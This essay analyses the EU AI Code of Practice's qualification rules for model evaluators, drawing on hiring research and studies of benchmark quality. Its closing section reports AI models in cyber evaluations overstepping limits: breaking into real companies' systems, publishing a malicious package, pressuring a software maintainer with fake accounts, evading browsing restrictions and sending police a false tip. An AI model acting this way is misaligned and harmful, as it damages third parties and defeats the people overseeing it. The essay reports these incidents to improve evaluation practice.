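The complaint that the rule imposes one profile is now hard to defend, since a company can comply without a single doctorate. Microsoft had asked for optional criteria, and the final criteria are indicative, which is close. BSA (2025), the business software industry's trade group, called the final Code more flexible and workable and said that the drafters had partially addressed some of its concerns. ALLAI's August 2025 list of signatories includes Microsoft, which suggests that the company could accept the staffing rules, although companies have to accept or reject the safety chapter as a whole.

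The complaint about the missing standard applies equally to the alternatives, which are also records of the past with no standard of readiness behind them. The drafters made the list fairer to candidates by adding them, but not better evidence of readiness. They may even have made it slightly worse evidence, because each added alternative can only let more people qualify.

The point about who devises tests and who runs them still partly holds. The engineers now count toward the requirement, but because of their general experience, not because they have run evaluations. A company with the arrangement Microsoft describes could easily comply without anyone checking the skills of the people who run the tests.

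If credentials are poor evidence of readiness, a rule-maker can remove them from the rule or ask for better evidence, so the part of Microsoft's argument that survives doesn't by itself justify removal. Microsoft chose removal, at least for the time being. It had come closer to asking for better evidence in its submission on the previous draft, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft* (2025). There it asked for measures to be as "outcome oriented as possible" and objected to quotas of engineering hours because they would lock in current methods and discourage automation. The same reasoning, applied to staff, would favour a requirement based on what assessors can do. Microsoft proposed no such requirement for evaluation teams in either submission.

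### What other organisations asked for

Few other organisations argued about degrees. Most of the public dispute was about whether to require outsiders to test models, which Soder and Oueslati considered probably the most contentious measure of the drafting process. CCIA called external risk assessments burdensome. DOT Europe, another industry lobby, told Euronews that the AI Act contains no obligation to use them, and Verfassungsblog published the same legal objection. These positions matter indirectly for qualifications, because if no outsider has to test a model, the evaluation depends on the quality of the internal team.

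Civil-society groups mostly wanted to improve expertise by adding people. The non-profit Partnership on AI, in *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*, welcomed mandatory external evaluations for some models, partly because independent assessment helps bring in the broad range of expertise the work needs. Soder and Oueslati went further, proposing that the AI Office run an accreditation scheme for external evaluators to secure high standards of competence, independence and organisational integrity. Their scheme would check an organisation's ability to do the work rather than a person's CV, but it would cover only external evaluators.

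ALLAI objected that emerging best practice in AI safety is often merely technical, and it wanted an approach that connects technical questions with ethical, legal and social ones. On that view, a team made up only of people with machine-learning doctorates would be too narrow, however good its members were. The objection is strongest for evaluations of harmful manipulation, where assessors have to judge what counts as distorting someone's beliefs, and weaker for tests of whether a model can take over a server.

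The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, summarises the Code in *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) as calling for external evaluators with relevant technical expertise, "academic or professional". This summary treats the two kinds of background equally.

Brundage wanted to rely less on documents. He suggested that external assessors could join a company as "employees for a week" every few months and then tell the EU whether it was complying. Assessors would get better at judging companies as they visited more of them, and they would see how a team works as well as who is on it. These visits would reveal more about an evaluation team than a list of degrees, though he did not propose them as a test of qualifications. Somebody would still have to decide who is qualified to be an assessor.

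The appliedAI Institute's *Code of Practice Position Paper* warned that complying with the draft's safety section would take significant institutional and financial resources, which makes compliance harder for European providers. The warning was not about credentials, but a strict credential rule would probably add to the problem. A very large company can employ a virologist for one evaluation a year, but a start-up usually can't. Soder and Oueslati make a related argument for external testing, which is that smaller providers have the most to gain from a larger and cheaper market for outside expertise because they depend on it more.

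### If Microsoft had won both of its requests

Microsoft's submission, which asked to drop the credential requirements for internal evaluators, also asked for external assessment to become optional. Microsoft pointed out that one of the Act's recitals allows internal or external testing as appropriate. It argued that evaluation science is young, that outside experts are scarce, and that there is no settled way to tell whether an external test is valid. It also wanted looser wording on external evaluators' qualifications, because no standard exists for their readiness.

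Under Microsoft's proposal, the Code would encourage external assessment before release but not require it. The encouragement would apply only if the model posed additional risks compared with existing models, the company lacked the internal expertise to assess those risks, and it could find qualified outsiders.

The condition about internal expertise is the troublesome one, because the company itself would presumably decide whether its expertise was sufficient, and with the internal criteria gone it would have nothing to compare its team against. A team that is behind on elicitation will tend to get low scores from a model and see nothing wrong with them. It would therefore be among the least likely to report needing help, so the encouragement would often fail where it was most needed. Microsoft was right about the shortage of outsiders, but the final Code addresses it more narrowly by excusing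 companies that search and fail to find anyone.

Several checks would have remained, among them the company's records. Under the Code, a company keeps a detailed description of its evaluations, including results and strategies, for at least ten years after the model goes on the market, and hands it over on request. A skilled reader could learn a lot about the team from it, but only if the AI Office asks for it and the reader knows what a complete evaluation would have contained.

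The AI Office can also evaluate a model itself under Article 92 of the Act. This would be the strongest of the remaining checks, since the office could compare its own result with the company's, but its value depends on how much access the office has to the model. BSA, commenting on a proposed implementing act, asked the Commission to remove all references to third-party access to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It argued that controlled access through an interface, joint testing or a secure environment would be enough. Its security concern is serious, because anyone who steals the weights has the model. But BSA also cited the ability to fine-tune a model as more power than regulators need, and the Code lists fine-tuning among the ways to draw out a model's full capability. An outside tester who could not fine-tune might repeat the internal team's underestimate and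 appear to confirm it.

Employees might speak up about a badly run evaluation. The Code lists the absence of retaliation as a sign of a healthy risk culture, but the chairs said in July 2025 that legal protection for whistleblowers still had gaps. Microsoft itself proposed more flexible ways to involve outsiders, such as letting them contribute to internal tests, responsible disclosure arrangements, and bug bounties, which pay people for finding flaws. These could well catch a flaw that an internal team had missed, but somebody would then have to trace it back to the evaluation and ask why the team had not found it.

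A signatory must also report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved, and must later supply an analysis of the root cause. These incident reports come after the harm has happened. Reports of near misses would give earlier warning that an evaluation had been wrong, but Microsoft asked the drafters to remove the duty to report them.

All of these checks examine the model, the records or the damage, and several work only after release. If both requests had been granted, still no provision would have directly addressed whether the assessors were competent.

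It is also unclear who would have written the missing standard. If criteria are optional until a standard exists, completing the standard ends the exemption, so a company that found the criteria a burden would have a reason to let the work go slowly, whatever its intentions. Microsoft does not oppose standards in general; its earlier submission suggested that the Code defer to technical standards for security measures where feasible, and named several existing ones. A large supplier might also want a recognised standard to reassure customers. But Soder and Oueslati doubt that customers can insist on one, because start-ups and small firms can usually only accept or reject the big providers' terms.

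External evaluators would have a better reason to help, since proof of competence would help them win business. But they would have few clients if external testing were optional. Soder and Oueslati argue that requiring external testing by default gives new evaluation organisations the certainty they need to enter the market, and that governments should support it with grants and competitions. Public bodies such as the AI Office have a reason to want a standard regardless of the market, but the office was already short of experts who could write one.

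The Code as adopted gives somewhat better incentives. Companies must normally find adequately qualified outsiders and explain their choice, so outside evaluators have clients who can use proof of competence. Under one recital, signatories may also be able to rely on international standards to the extent that these cover the Code's provisions. Incentives are weaker for internal teams, because a large company can satisfy the list in Appendix 3.4 with its existing employees and would gain little by paying for a standard to replace that list.

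## Do degrees, publications and years of experience predict good work?

Microsoft complained that nobody had shown that a PhD makes a difference to an assessor's work. To test this directly, researchers could give one model to many evaluation teams, some with the Code's credentials and some without, and compare the teams' findings. Without such a test, the largest body of relevant evidence comes from hiring, where psychologists have spent more than a century comparing what employers knew about applicants with how well the same people later did the job.

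### How much a criterion tells an employer

Predictive validity is how closely a selection criterion tracks later performance. Researchers usually give it as a correlation, r, which is 0 if the criterion is useless and 1 if it predicts performance perfectly. It is hard to get a feel for a correlation of 0.10, so it helps to turn it into odds. Suppose an employer compares two random applicants and picks the one who ranks higher on the criterion. If scores and performance both follow bell curves, the chance that this applicant is also the better performer is

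1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

with the arcsine in radians. The gap between the two applicants' scores and the gap between their performances also have a correlation of r, and the formula gives the chance that both gaps point the same way. At r = 0.10 the employer picks the better performer about 53% of the time, against 50% for a coin toss. At r = 0.33 the figure is 61%.

Schmidt and Hunter (1998) used meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, to summarize 85 years of research on 19 selection methods. Their summary became the standard reference. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) revised many of its figures, mostly downwards. The odds below use the newer figure where there is one.

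| Criterion | Schmidt and Hunter | Sackett and colleagues | Evidence behind the newer figure | Chance of picking the better of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | Two meta-analyses, of 36 and 69 studies | 64% |
| Job-knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 59 studies, 3,965 people | 63% |
| Work-sample test | 0.54 | 0.33 | 54 studies, 10,469 people | 61% |
| Years of education | 0.10 | No estimate | None | 53% |
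| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | 32 studies, 8,463 people | 52% |

In a structured interview, every applicant answers the same job-related questions, and the interviewers score the answers by a fixed scheme. In a work-sample test, applicants do part of the job. Schmidt and Hunter give the example of repairing a series of faulty electric motors. Applicants for an assessor job might have to work out from a log why an agent scored zero.

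Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* that the criteria at the top of the list are specific to the job. None of them predicts performance very well by itself. An employer who relies on structured interviews alone picks the worse of two applicants more than a third of the time.

How well each measure predicts performance also varies between workplaces. Sackett and colleagues estimate a range of correlations that should cover 80% of settings, and its lower end is 0.21 for work samples and −0.07 for years of experience. So work samples are nearly always of some use, while in some workplaces more experienced applicants perform slightly worse. However, in the data they use, White test-takers outscore Black test-takers by 0.67 standard deviations on work samples, compared with 0.23 on structured interviews, so replacing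 a degree requirement with a practical test wouldn't automatically make selection fairer.

### Why a criterion looks weaker among people already selected on it

An employer can only measure the performance of people it has hired. Suppose it hires the top half of applicants by test score. The standard deviation of scores among those hired is then 60% of that among all applicants, and a correlation of 0.30 between scores and performance in the whole pool shrinks to about 0.19 among the employees. Researchers call this effect range restriction and correct for it by adjusting the observed correlation upwards.

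Many of the older corrections were too large because researchers took them from studies of applicants, where selection can severely narrow the spread of test scores, and applied them to all studies. In about 80% of the studies, researchers had tested current employees, whom the firm had chosen in some other way, such as by interview. Choosing people by interview hardly narrows the spread of their test scores. Sackett and colleagues calculate that even if interview ratings and test scores correlate at 0.50, the spread stays at 90% or more of its original size unless the firm hires fewer than about one applicant in ten.

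Researchers also correct for the unreliability of supervisors' performance ratings. For job-knowledge tests, dividing the observed correlation of 0.31 by the square root of the ratings' assumed reliability, 0.60, gives the 0.40 in the table. Sackett and colleagues keep this correction. Schmidt and Hunter had made no range correction to the work-sample figure, so its drop from 0.54 to 0.33 reflects newer data.

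*Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation* (Oh, Le and Roth, 2023) disputes the advice not to correct studies of current employees. This dispute makes little difference to the findings on credentials, because even in Schmidt and Hunter's table, with its generous corrections, years of education ranks level with an applicant's interests and above only handwriting analysis and age.

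Range restriction matters more when an AI company looks at its own staff. If everyone on the evaluation team has a doctorate, the company can't learn whether doctorates predict good work by comparing team members. If it hires people without doctorates only when their previous work is outstanding, those people may well do better than their colleagues with doctorates. The company might then conclude that a doctorate doesn't predict good work, even though it could have been quite a good predictor among all applicants. For the same reason, the fact that a company's best evaluator never finished university is only weak evidence that degrees don't predict good work.

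### What a degree predicts

Schmidt and Hunter took the figure of 0.10 for education from a review published in 1984. *Does education level matter?* (2009), a post on a blog about personnel testing, lists the main results of a meta-analysis of nearly 300 studies that Ng and Feldman published in 2009. Education level correlated at 0.09 with supervisors' ratings, almost the same as the earlier figure, but at 0.25 with ratings of creativity and 0.24 with objective measures of performance.

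Ng and Feldman concluded that education has "quite robust validity" as a screening device. The blogger was unimpressed, pointing out that structured interviews and ability tests predict performance much better. For model evaluation, how well education predicts performance depends partly on which measure of performance is closest to the work. A supervisor can't easily see that an assessor has missed a capability, so supervisors' ratings may be a poor guide to who is good at finding capabilities. Designing a test for a new danger also takes some creativity. If the relevant correlation is 0.24, the more educated of two candidates is the better performer about 58% of the time, which is a meaningful advantage but smaller than a work sample gives.

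Assessors have to learn new tools every few months, so it matters whether people with more education learn faster at work. Schmidt and Hunter give a correlation of 0.20 between years of education and performance in job training, but Ng and Feldman found −0.03.

Academic performance seems to matter more than length of study. *Making the grade?* (2024), another meta-analysis, found a correlation of 0.21 between academic performance and job performance, based on 114 samples. The Code's research criterion doesn't distinguish a brilliant thesis from one that barely passed.

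These studies mostly measure education in years or levels, while a doctorate requirement only separates people who have one from people who don't. That makes the odds slightly better. If half the applicants held a doctorate and it correlated with performance at 0.10, a random holder would outperform a random non-holder about 56% of the time. An employer hiring thousands of people can benefit from that small advantage, but the AI Office needs to know whether one particular team of six can run one particular evaluation, and a criterion this weak is little help with that.

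However, the evidence doesn't show that education is irrelevant, because people who lack the basic knowledge for a job usually don't apply for it. Few people who know no biology apply to test a model's knowledge of viruses, for example, so the studies can't measure how badly they would do. A credential may still help screen out plainly unqualified applicants, even if it is nearly useless for ranking the rest.

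### What years of experience predict

Experience predicts good work no better than a degree does, though it looks like a more practical criterion. *A meta-analysis of the criterion-related validity of prehire work experience* (Van Iddekinge, Arnold and colleagues, 2019) combined 81 samples of workers. Across the 44 samples that measured job performance, with 11,785 people, experience before hiring correlated with performance at 0.06. Experience correlated with performance in training at 0.11 and did not predict who would leave.

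Even relevant experience predicts performance only weakly, though the Code's work criterion requires three years in a "directly relevant" field. Van Iddekinge and colleagues found a correlation of just 0.07 when they looked only at experience with tasks, jobs or occupations like the new one. By this evidence, choosing the applicant with more relevant experience picks the better performer about 52% of the time.

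This result also weakens the case for the Code's requirement that external evaluators be experienced in conducting model evaluations. The amount of experience may be a poor guide to its quality. If two people have each spent three years on cyber evaluations, one may have read every transcript while the other launched the runs and copied out the pass rates.

There are two exceptions, though few studies support either. Experience predicts performance somewhat better when people have just started a new job, and experience with particular tasks predicts how well they do in training. Both could matter for assessors, who are partly beginners again whenever a new kind of model arrives. Someone who has debugged long agent runs before would probably get the next one working faster, but that doesn't mean ten years of this experience are better than two.

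Part of the problem may be that employers count experience without examining it. Schmidt and Hunter's table includes two methods of judging an applicant's training and experience. In the point method, employers award points for things like years worked and courses taken, and the total correlates with performance at 0.11. A rule requiring "three years" of experience is close to this method. In the behavioural consistency method, applicants describe relevant achievements and trained judges score them. These scores correlate with performance at 0.45, which would raise the odds from 54% to 65%. The 0.45 may be too high, because Sackett and colleagues didn't re-estimate it and it could contain the same overcorrection as other figures from that period. But the gap between the two methods is large enough that some of it would probably remain after correction.

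### Do the results carry over to research?

Schmidt and Hunter say that their conclusions apply mainly to the middle 62% of American jobs by complexity, such as skilled manual work and mid-level office work. Working out whether an AI model can take over a network is much harder than most of those jobs. Some criteria predict performance better in complex jobs. For example, Schmidt and Hunter's correlation between tests of general mental ability and performance rises from 0.23 in unskilled jobs to 0.58 in professional and managerial ones. Ng and Feldman looked for a similar pattern with education and found only mixed and weak effects of job complexity.

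Differences in ability could well matter even among highly able assessors. *Ability-performance relationships in education and employment* (2011) examined four large data sets and found that the link between ability and performance was commonly stronger at the top of the ability range than at the bottom. However, the study measured ability directly, so it doesn't show whether degrees reveal those differences.

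The closest evidence on doctorates comes from inventors. In *Life-cycle Productivity of Industrial Inventors*, Onishi and Nagaoka (2012) followed 1,731 inventors at Japanese companies. Although inventors with PhDs start their careers later, those with ordinary PhDs produced significantly more each year than inventors with other levels of education, measured by both patents and citations from later patents. The advantage remained after the researchers accounted for personal characteristics and working environment.

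This finding supports the Code's research criterion more than anything in the general hiring studies does. Industrial inventors, like assessors, do technical research inside a company, and the outcome measured is their actual output. But an inventor with one valuable patent and nine failures may have had an excellent year, while an evaluation team that catches one dangerous capability and misses nine has failed. The habits that produce many inventions may not lead someone to check whether a target reset properly.

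How well a degree matches the job also seems to matter. Igna (2018), in *The effects of educational mismatch on inventor productivity*, studied Swedish inventors between 2003 and 2010. Those with more education than their job required filed more patents than colleagues who had only the required education, but fewer than equally educated people whose jobs required that education. Similarly, writing a thesis on speech recognition might well make a machine-learning researcher a better assessor, though the researcher would probably do even better work in speech recognition.

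### How a degree can be informative without teaching the skill

People with doctorates may do better research because the doctorate taught them how, or because people who were already good at research are more likely to finish one. The economist Michael Spence showed in 1973 that employers could reasonably rely on a degree even if it taught nothing.

A degree that teaches nothing useful can still signal ability if less capable people find it harder to get. Suppose employers pay doctorate holders €200,000 more over a career because they believe them to be more capable. A doctorate costs a capable person €120,000 in lost earnings and effort, leaving a gain of €80,000. A less capable person needs more years and more help, which raises the cost to €250,000 and leaves a loss of €50,000. Only capable people then take doctorates, so the employers' belief is correct. The degree works as a signal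 as long as the extra pay lies between the two costs.

In Japan, a researcher can earn a doctorate by submitting a dissertation without taking the doctoral course, in which case the university only certifies the work. Onishi and Nagaoka compared the two kinds of doctorate. Their Japanese-language summary, *企業内研究者のライフサイクル発明生産性*, reports that the dissertation-only holders were somewhat more productive than those who took the course, but the difference was not statistically significant. If doctoral courses were what made people productive, one would expect those who took them to be more productive.

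The comparison is inconclusive, because someone who writes a dissertation while working in industry has probably already shown research ability and may have learned on the job what others learned at university. Still, it suggests that the certificate can be good evidence even without the course, as Spence's model predicts.

A degree can help a rule-maker identify good assessors even if it taught them nothing, but how well it does so depends on what it signals. If it mostly signals general ability, it will predict performance only weakly. Schmidt and Hunter put the correlation between education and ability at about 0.55 in the general population. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* pools 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people, and puts the correlation between ability and job performance at 0.22. If education predicted performance only by revealing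 ability, the two would correlate at roughly 0.55 × 0.22, or 0.12, which is close to what the hiring studies find. The correlation would be lower among applicants for a single job, because their education varies less.

A doctorate is probably also evidence of persistence and some ability to do research. It can't be used to judge whether someone has used the current model's tools, because skill with those tools doesn't make it easier to earn a doctorate in virology.

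Signals can also stop working. In the example, if a rule made doctorates so valuable that employers paid €260,000 extra for them, less capable people would also gain by getting one, and the degree would no longer separate the two groups. The Code covers perhaps a few dozen evaluation teams in Europe, far too few to have that effect on doctorates in general. The signal also fails if the cost falls for less capable people. If a doctorate cost them €150,000 instead of €250,000, they would gain by getting one even at the original pay. Something like this is now happening to publications.

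### Publications when AI can write the paper

A publication used to be fairly good evidence that its authors could do the kind of work it described. Michlbauer's research on inventors gives this some support. Inventors who obtained their first patent quickly, or whose first patent attracted many citations, were more productive over their careers. This seems to be because they were more able, since early success didn't bring them larger employers or more research time. Their later output fell back towards the average, so judging someone by one early success overestimates their ability.

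That inference assumes that the person whose name is on the work did the thinking. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, no longer assumes this. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI tools have made it much easier to write a paper that solves an important open problem without understanding the problem, the area or the reasons for studying it. Someone who does this probably couldn't explain the result well or say what should come next.

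The Code's research criterion uses peer reviewers' verdict on a paper as evidence about its author. Peer review can establish that a proof is correct and important, and a good paper should pass even if an AI model wrote it. Judging a paper was nearly the same as judging its author before AI models could write papers.

STOC's remedy for its 2027 conference is to assess authors as well as papers. Every paper needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author, visible on screen, explains the problem, the main ideas and the difficulties. Authors may use AI to prepare their slides but must give the talk themselves. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits. In Spence's terms, the conference is trying to make publishing a paper difficult again for people who don't understand it. This will work only up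 to a point, because a determined author could presumably rehearse an AI-written script, and reviewers don't have to watch the video.

The organisers also limited each author to five papers and made all submissions public under the authors' names. They had received about 800 submissions in each of the two previous years and expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without the new rules. The public list has 1,665 papers. Machine learning, where much of the research on model evaluation appears, has grown faster. By STOC's count, submissions to ICLR, one of the field's main conferences, tripled from 20,000 to 60,000 in a year. Unless the number of competent reviewers tripled too, each paper now gets less attention, and peer review is weaker evidence of quality than it was when the drafters wrote "peer-reviewed" into the Code in July 2025.

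Conferences increasingly rely on authors to disclose how they used AI. FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, banned AI-generated text for 2026. *Preparing for FAccT 2027* (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026) announced that authors may use AI to create content for the 2027 conference if they disclose it and take full responsibility. In principle, an employer or regulator could read these disclosures to find out what the authors did and what AI did.

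In *How Will We Judge?* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow expects authors to word disclosures carefully, and perhaps misleadingly, once departments use them to judge people. Recommendation letters, the traditional way to learn what a junior author contributed, are no longer much help either, because many now seem to be AI-generated.

Fortnow complains that departments were counting papers instead of reading them even before AI, and repeats a saying that "Deans can't read but they can count." This is the point method applied to researchers, and AI has made the count much easier to inflate.

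Fortnow recommends guidelines from a group of theory faculty. The group suggests that departments consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, and test more thoroughly whether the candidate understands them, for example in a talk at the blackboard. Candidates may submit any number of earlier works. The group evidently thinks that earlier works are safer evidence of a candidate's ability than later ones.

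Theoretical computer science is an extreme case, since a proof is a text and an AI model can write all of it. A biological evaluation may need laboratory work that a model can't do alone, but much of what evaluation teams publish is software, test questions and statistical analysis, which AI can also produce. The Code's method criterion includes a partial safeguard, because a method can qualify by being widely used, and other teams are likely to discover if it doesn't work. However, wide use doesn't show whether the person who published the method could repair it.

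The faculty group's cut-off date creates a trade-off for employers choosing assessors. A paper written before AI could do most of the work is better evidence that its authors understood what they wrote, but it is evidence about testing models that nobody uses any more.

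## Do highly qualified people produce sound AI evaluations?

Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison of evaluations by people with and without doctorates. It would be expensive, because the organisers would need a model whose abilities they already knew, dozens of teams and enough computing time for all of them. *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* is a smaller, related study by MATS, a fellowship for AI safety researchers. MATS had about 394 applicants assess a hypothetical research direction and tested whether their scores predict who gets ranked in the selection. The study doesn't compare those scores with the quality of anyone's later work.

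The indirect evidence comes mostly from work that experts have already done. It can show what kinds of mistakes they make and how often, but it has no comparison group to establish whether people without degrees would have made more.

### Peer-reviewed benchmarks

Peer-reviewed publications count towards the Code's research criterion, so it matters how good peer-reviewed evaluations are. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts examine 445 papers from leading conferences, each introducing or substantially changing a benchmark for language models. They focused on construct validity, or how far a benchmark's score is evidence about the ability it is supposed to measure. A reasoning test has little construct validity if a model can pass it by reciting memorised answers.

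Almost all the papers had a weakness. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results, so readers of the rest would often have no warning that a difference between models could be due to chance. For example, if one model scores 62% on 100 questions and another scores 57%, the standard error of the difference is about seven points (treating the two scores as independent), so the five-point lead may well be luck.

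About 27% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on questions that were easy to obtain. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators, so it uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A good score on it is therefore weak evidence of how well a model handles more awkward numbers. Just over half of the papers presented any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to, and fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

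Research training is supposed to prevent faults like these. The authors had all published at peer-reviewed conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML, and many could probably meet the Code's research criterion if their subject were relevant to the risk. So meeting the criterion doesn't guarantee a sound evaluation. The sample differs from an internal team's work, though. Few of these benchmarks tested for dangerous capabilities, and an academic who publishes a weak benchmark doesn't have to decide whether to release a model based on it. The reviewers also coded papers and not authors, so nobody can use their data to check whether teams with more doctorates did better.

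In the same review, two reviewers independently read each of 46 randomly chosen papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a yes-or-no question, that corresponds to giving the same answer about 76% of the time. If the AI Office asked two experts whether a company had designed its evaluation well, it should expect them to differ on a fair number of points.

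### Wrong answers in an expert exam

A carefully designed evaluation can still contain wrong answers. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,500 questions at roughly doctoral level, meant to be too hard for the best models of the time. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, audited the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions using one of its own agents and independent subject experts. Ríos (2025) reports in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* that peer-reviewed literature directly contradicted around 30% of the official answers to these questions and supported around 50%. The remaining 20% or so depended on interpretation.

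The exam's makers, Phan and colleagues, responded with their own check and revised their paper. They estimated an error rate of 18% for a subset of questions centred on health. The figure rises to 25%, close to FutureHouse's result, if one dissenting expert is enough to flag a question, so much of the gap between the two audits may come from how many dissenting experts each required. Even 18% is a lot for an exam that leading companies use to compare their models.

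FutureHouse attributed the exam's errors to the question writers' incentives, because the exam kept only questions that frontier models got wrong. The experts' lack of knowledge is probably not the main cause. Suppose experts write 1,000 questions and give the wrong answer to 50 of them. If models answer 85% of the 950 sound questions correctly, the organisers discard those and keep about 143. Nearly all 50 bad questions also survive, because a model that gives the true answer is marked wrong. The share of bad questions therefore rises from 5% of those written to about 26% of the exam.

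Better experts would help less than one might expect. If they got only 2% of the original answers wrong, about 12% of the questions in the final exam would still be bad. A second check of the original surviving questions that caught four out of five bad ones would lower the rate to about 7%. The reviewers had little opportunity to do that. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, they spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check its accuracy fully.

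An internal team could make the same mistake with a biological evaluation. If its virologist writes 200 questions and the team keeps only the 40 that the previous model failed, the new model's score will understate its knowledge. To notice this, someone has to understand how selection distorts a sample, but they don't need to know any virology.

### How much specialists know about their own specialty

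Some biological evaluations use questions that are hard even for specialists. The Virology Capabilities Test covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting, and virology experts wrote and reviewed its questions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for the 107 of 279 questions that need no images, and warns readers not to treat them as results for the whole test. An assessor who left out that warning would misrepresent the results, because the model did not take most of the test.

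SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, reports that the median expert biologist scored below 31% on a related test, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, even though each expert answered questions tailored to their own area.

A rule that treats a doctorate in virology as evidence of domain knowledge may overlook gaps in practical knowledge. Suppose a model advises a user on why a cell culture keeps dying, and the company's only virologist has to judge whether the advice would work. The virologist may never have encountered the problem. Such practical knowledge seems narrower than the name of a degree suggests, and may be narrower than a specialty.

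The comparison is a little unfair to the experts, because answering a difficult question is harder than checking an answer with the literature and a marking scheme. It also depends on the answer key being correct. When most specialists disagree with the official answer, they are usually wrong, but the audit of Humanity's Last Exam shows that an organiser can't assume this. Having several experts answer each question independently, before they see the key, would help to separate hard questions from bad ones. A company with only one virologist can't do this, however good that virologist's record is.

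### How often experienced researchers agree

Much of an assessor's work has no answer key, such as deciding which threats to test for and whether the company would learn anything from a proposed test. The nearest evidence on this kind of judgement is about research proposals. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety to score 135 AI-written proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal.

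When one researcher preferred one proposal to another, a second researcher who had judged them separately agreed 53% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores, but this alone didn't improve agreement with people outside the pair, which was 49% afterwards. It reached 68% only for revised judgements in which the researcher reported strong confidence, which were fewer than a fifth of the total. The 68% figure is based on 65 comparisons, so the true rate could easily be under 60% or close to 80%.

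Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and sorted the causes of disagreement. In 23% of cases, the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new settings. In 21%, they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently. In 17%, one of them had misread the proposal. Unfamiliarity with earlier research, which a doctorate ought to reduce, accounted for only 9%.

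Perhaps the proposals were unusually hard to tell apart, since the same AI system wrote all of them. But the final benchmark keeps only confident judgements with a gap of at least two points between the scores, and other researchers agree with those an estimated 77% of the time. So experts' judgement is informative when they are sure and the difference in quality is large. When a regulator asks a single expert whether a team is good enough, the expert will often be unsure and have no large difference to judge.

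METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined part of a risk report that Anthropic issued in February 2026, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had used a survey about the use of its models. METR criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and said that the cited results were little evidence about the overall level of risk. Social scientists are familiar with survey design, but it is probably a minor part of most machine-learning doctorates. The people who ran the survey may have been excellent researchers in another discipline.

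### Tests that reached real systems

An evaluation can also do harm while it runs. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cyber evaluations. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which a Claude model broke into the real systems of three organisations. The model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner, Irregular.

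In four of the runs, the partner had given an invented company the name of a real website. Claude had trouble reaching the simulated target, so it found the real company online, attacked that instead and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, it published a malicious software package in a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.

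Preventing this would not have required a doctorate. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped to reveal the problem sooner, and that both organisations could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. The earliest incidents date from April, but Anthropic did not begin its review until 23 July. It had identified all three incidents by the end of the next day, which suggests that its staff were able to find them but had no routine for looking. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

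The British government's evaluators at UK AISI also had an incident that month. They had deliberately switched on internet access, as was then standard in their cyber tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, described in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI says the attempt caused no real-world harm.

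Later cases were milder and, in some ways, harder to foresee. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) lists four kinds of behaviour. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around its browsing tool's limits. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies, although Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

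Loupia (2026), in *Anthropic coupe l’accès à Internet de ses IA pendant leurs tests*, reports that during a test with an ordinary task, Claude Haiku 4.5 used a form to send the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic noticed two months later and has since cut internet access for all its internal evaluations. Haiku is the company's small, cheap model, so a team that took precautions only with the most capable models would have missed this.

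Engineering experience is the only qualification the Code lists that is closely related to the skills evaluators need, and only if it is the right kind of engineering.

| What went wrong | What would probably have prevented or caught it | Nearest qualification in the Code's list |
|---|---|---|
| Test machines had internet access that nobody knew about | Trying every network route before the first run | Engineering experience, if it included isolating systems |
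| An invented company shared its name with a real website | Searching for each invented name | None |
| Nobody noticed the April incidents until July | Live monitoring, with someone assigned to respond | None |
| A model sent a form to a real police force | Blocking submissions to outside websites | Engineering experience, as above |
| The government's evaluators left internet access on as models became more capable | Reconsidering accepted risks for every new model | None |

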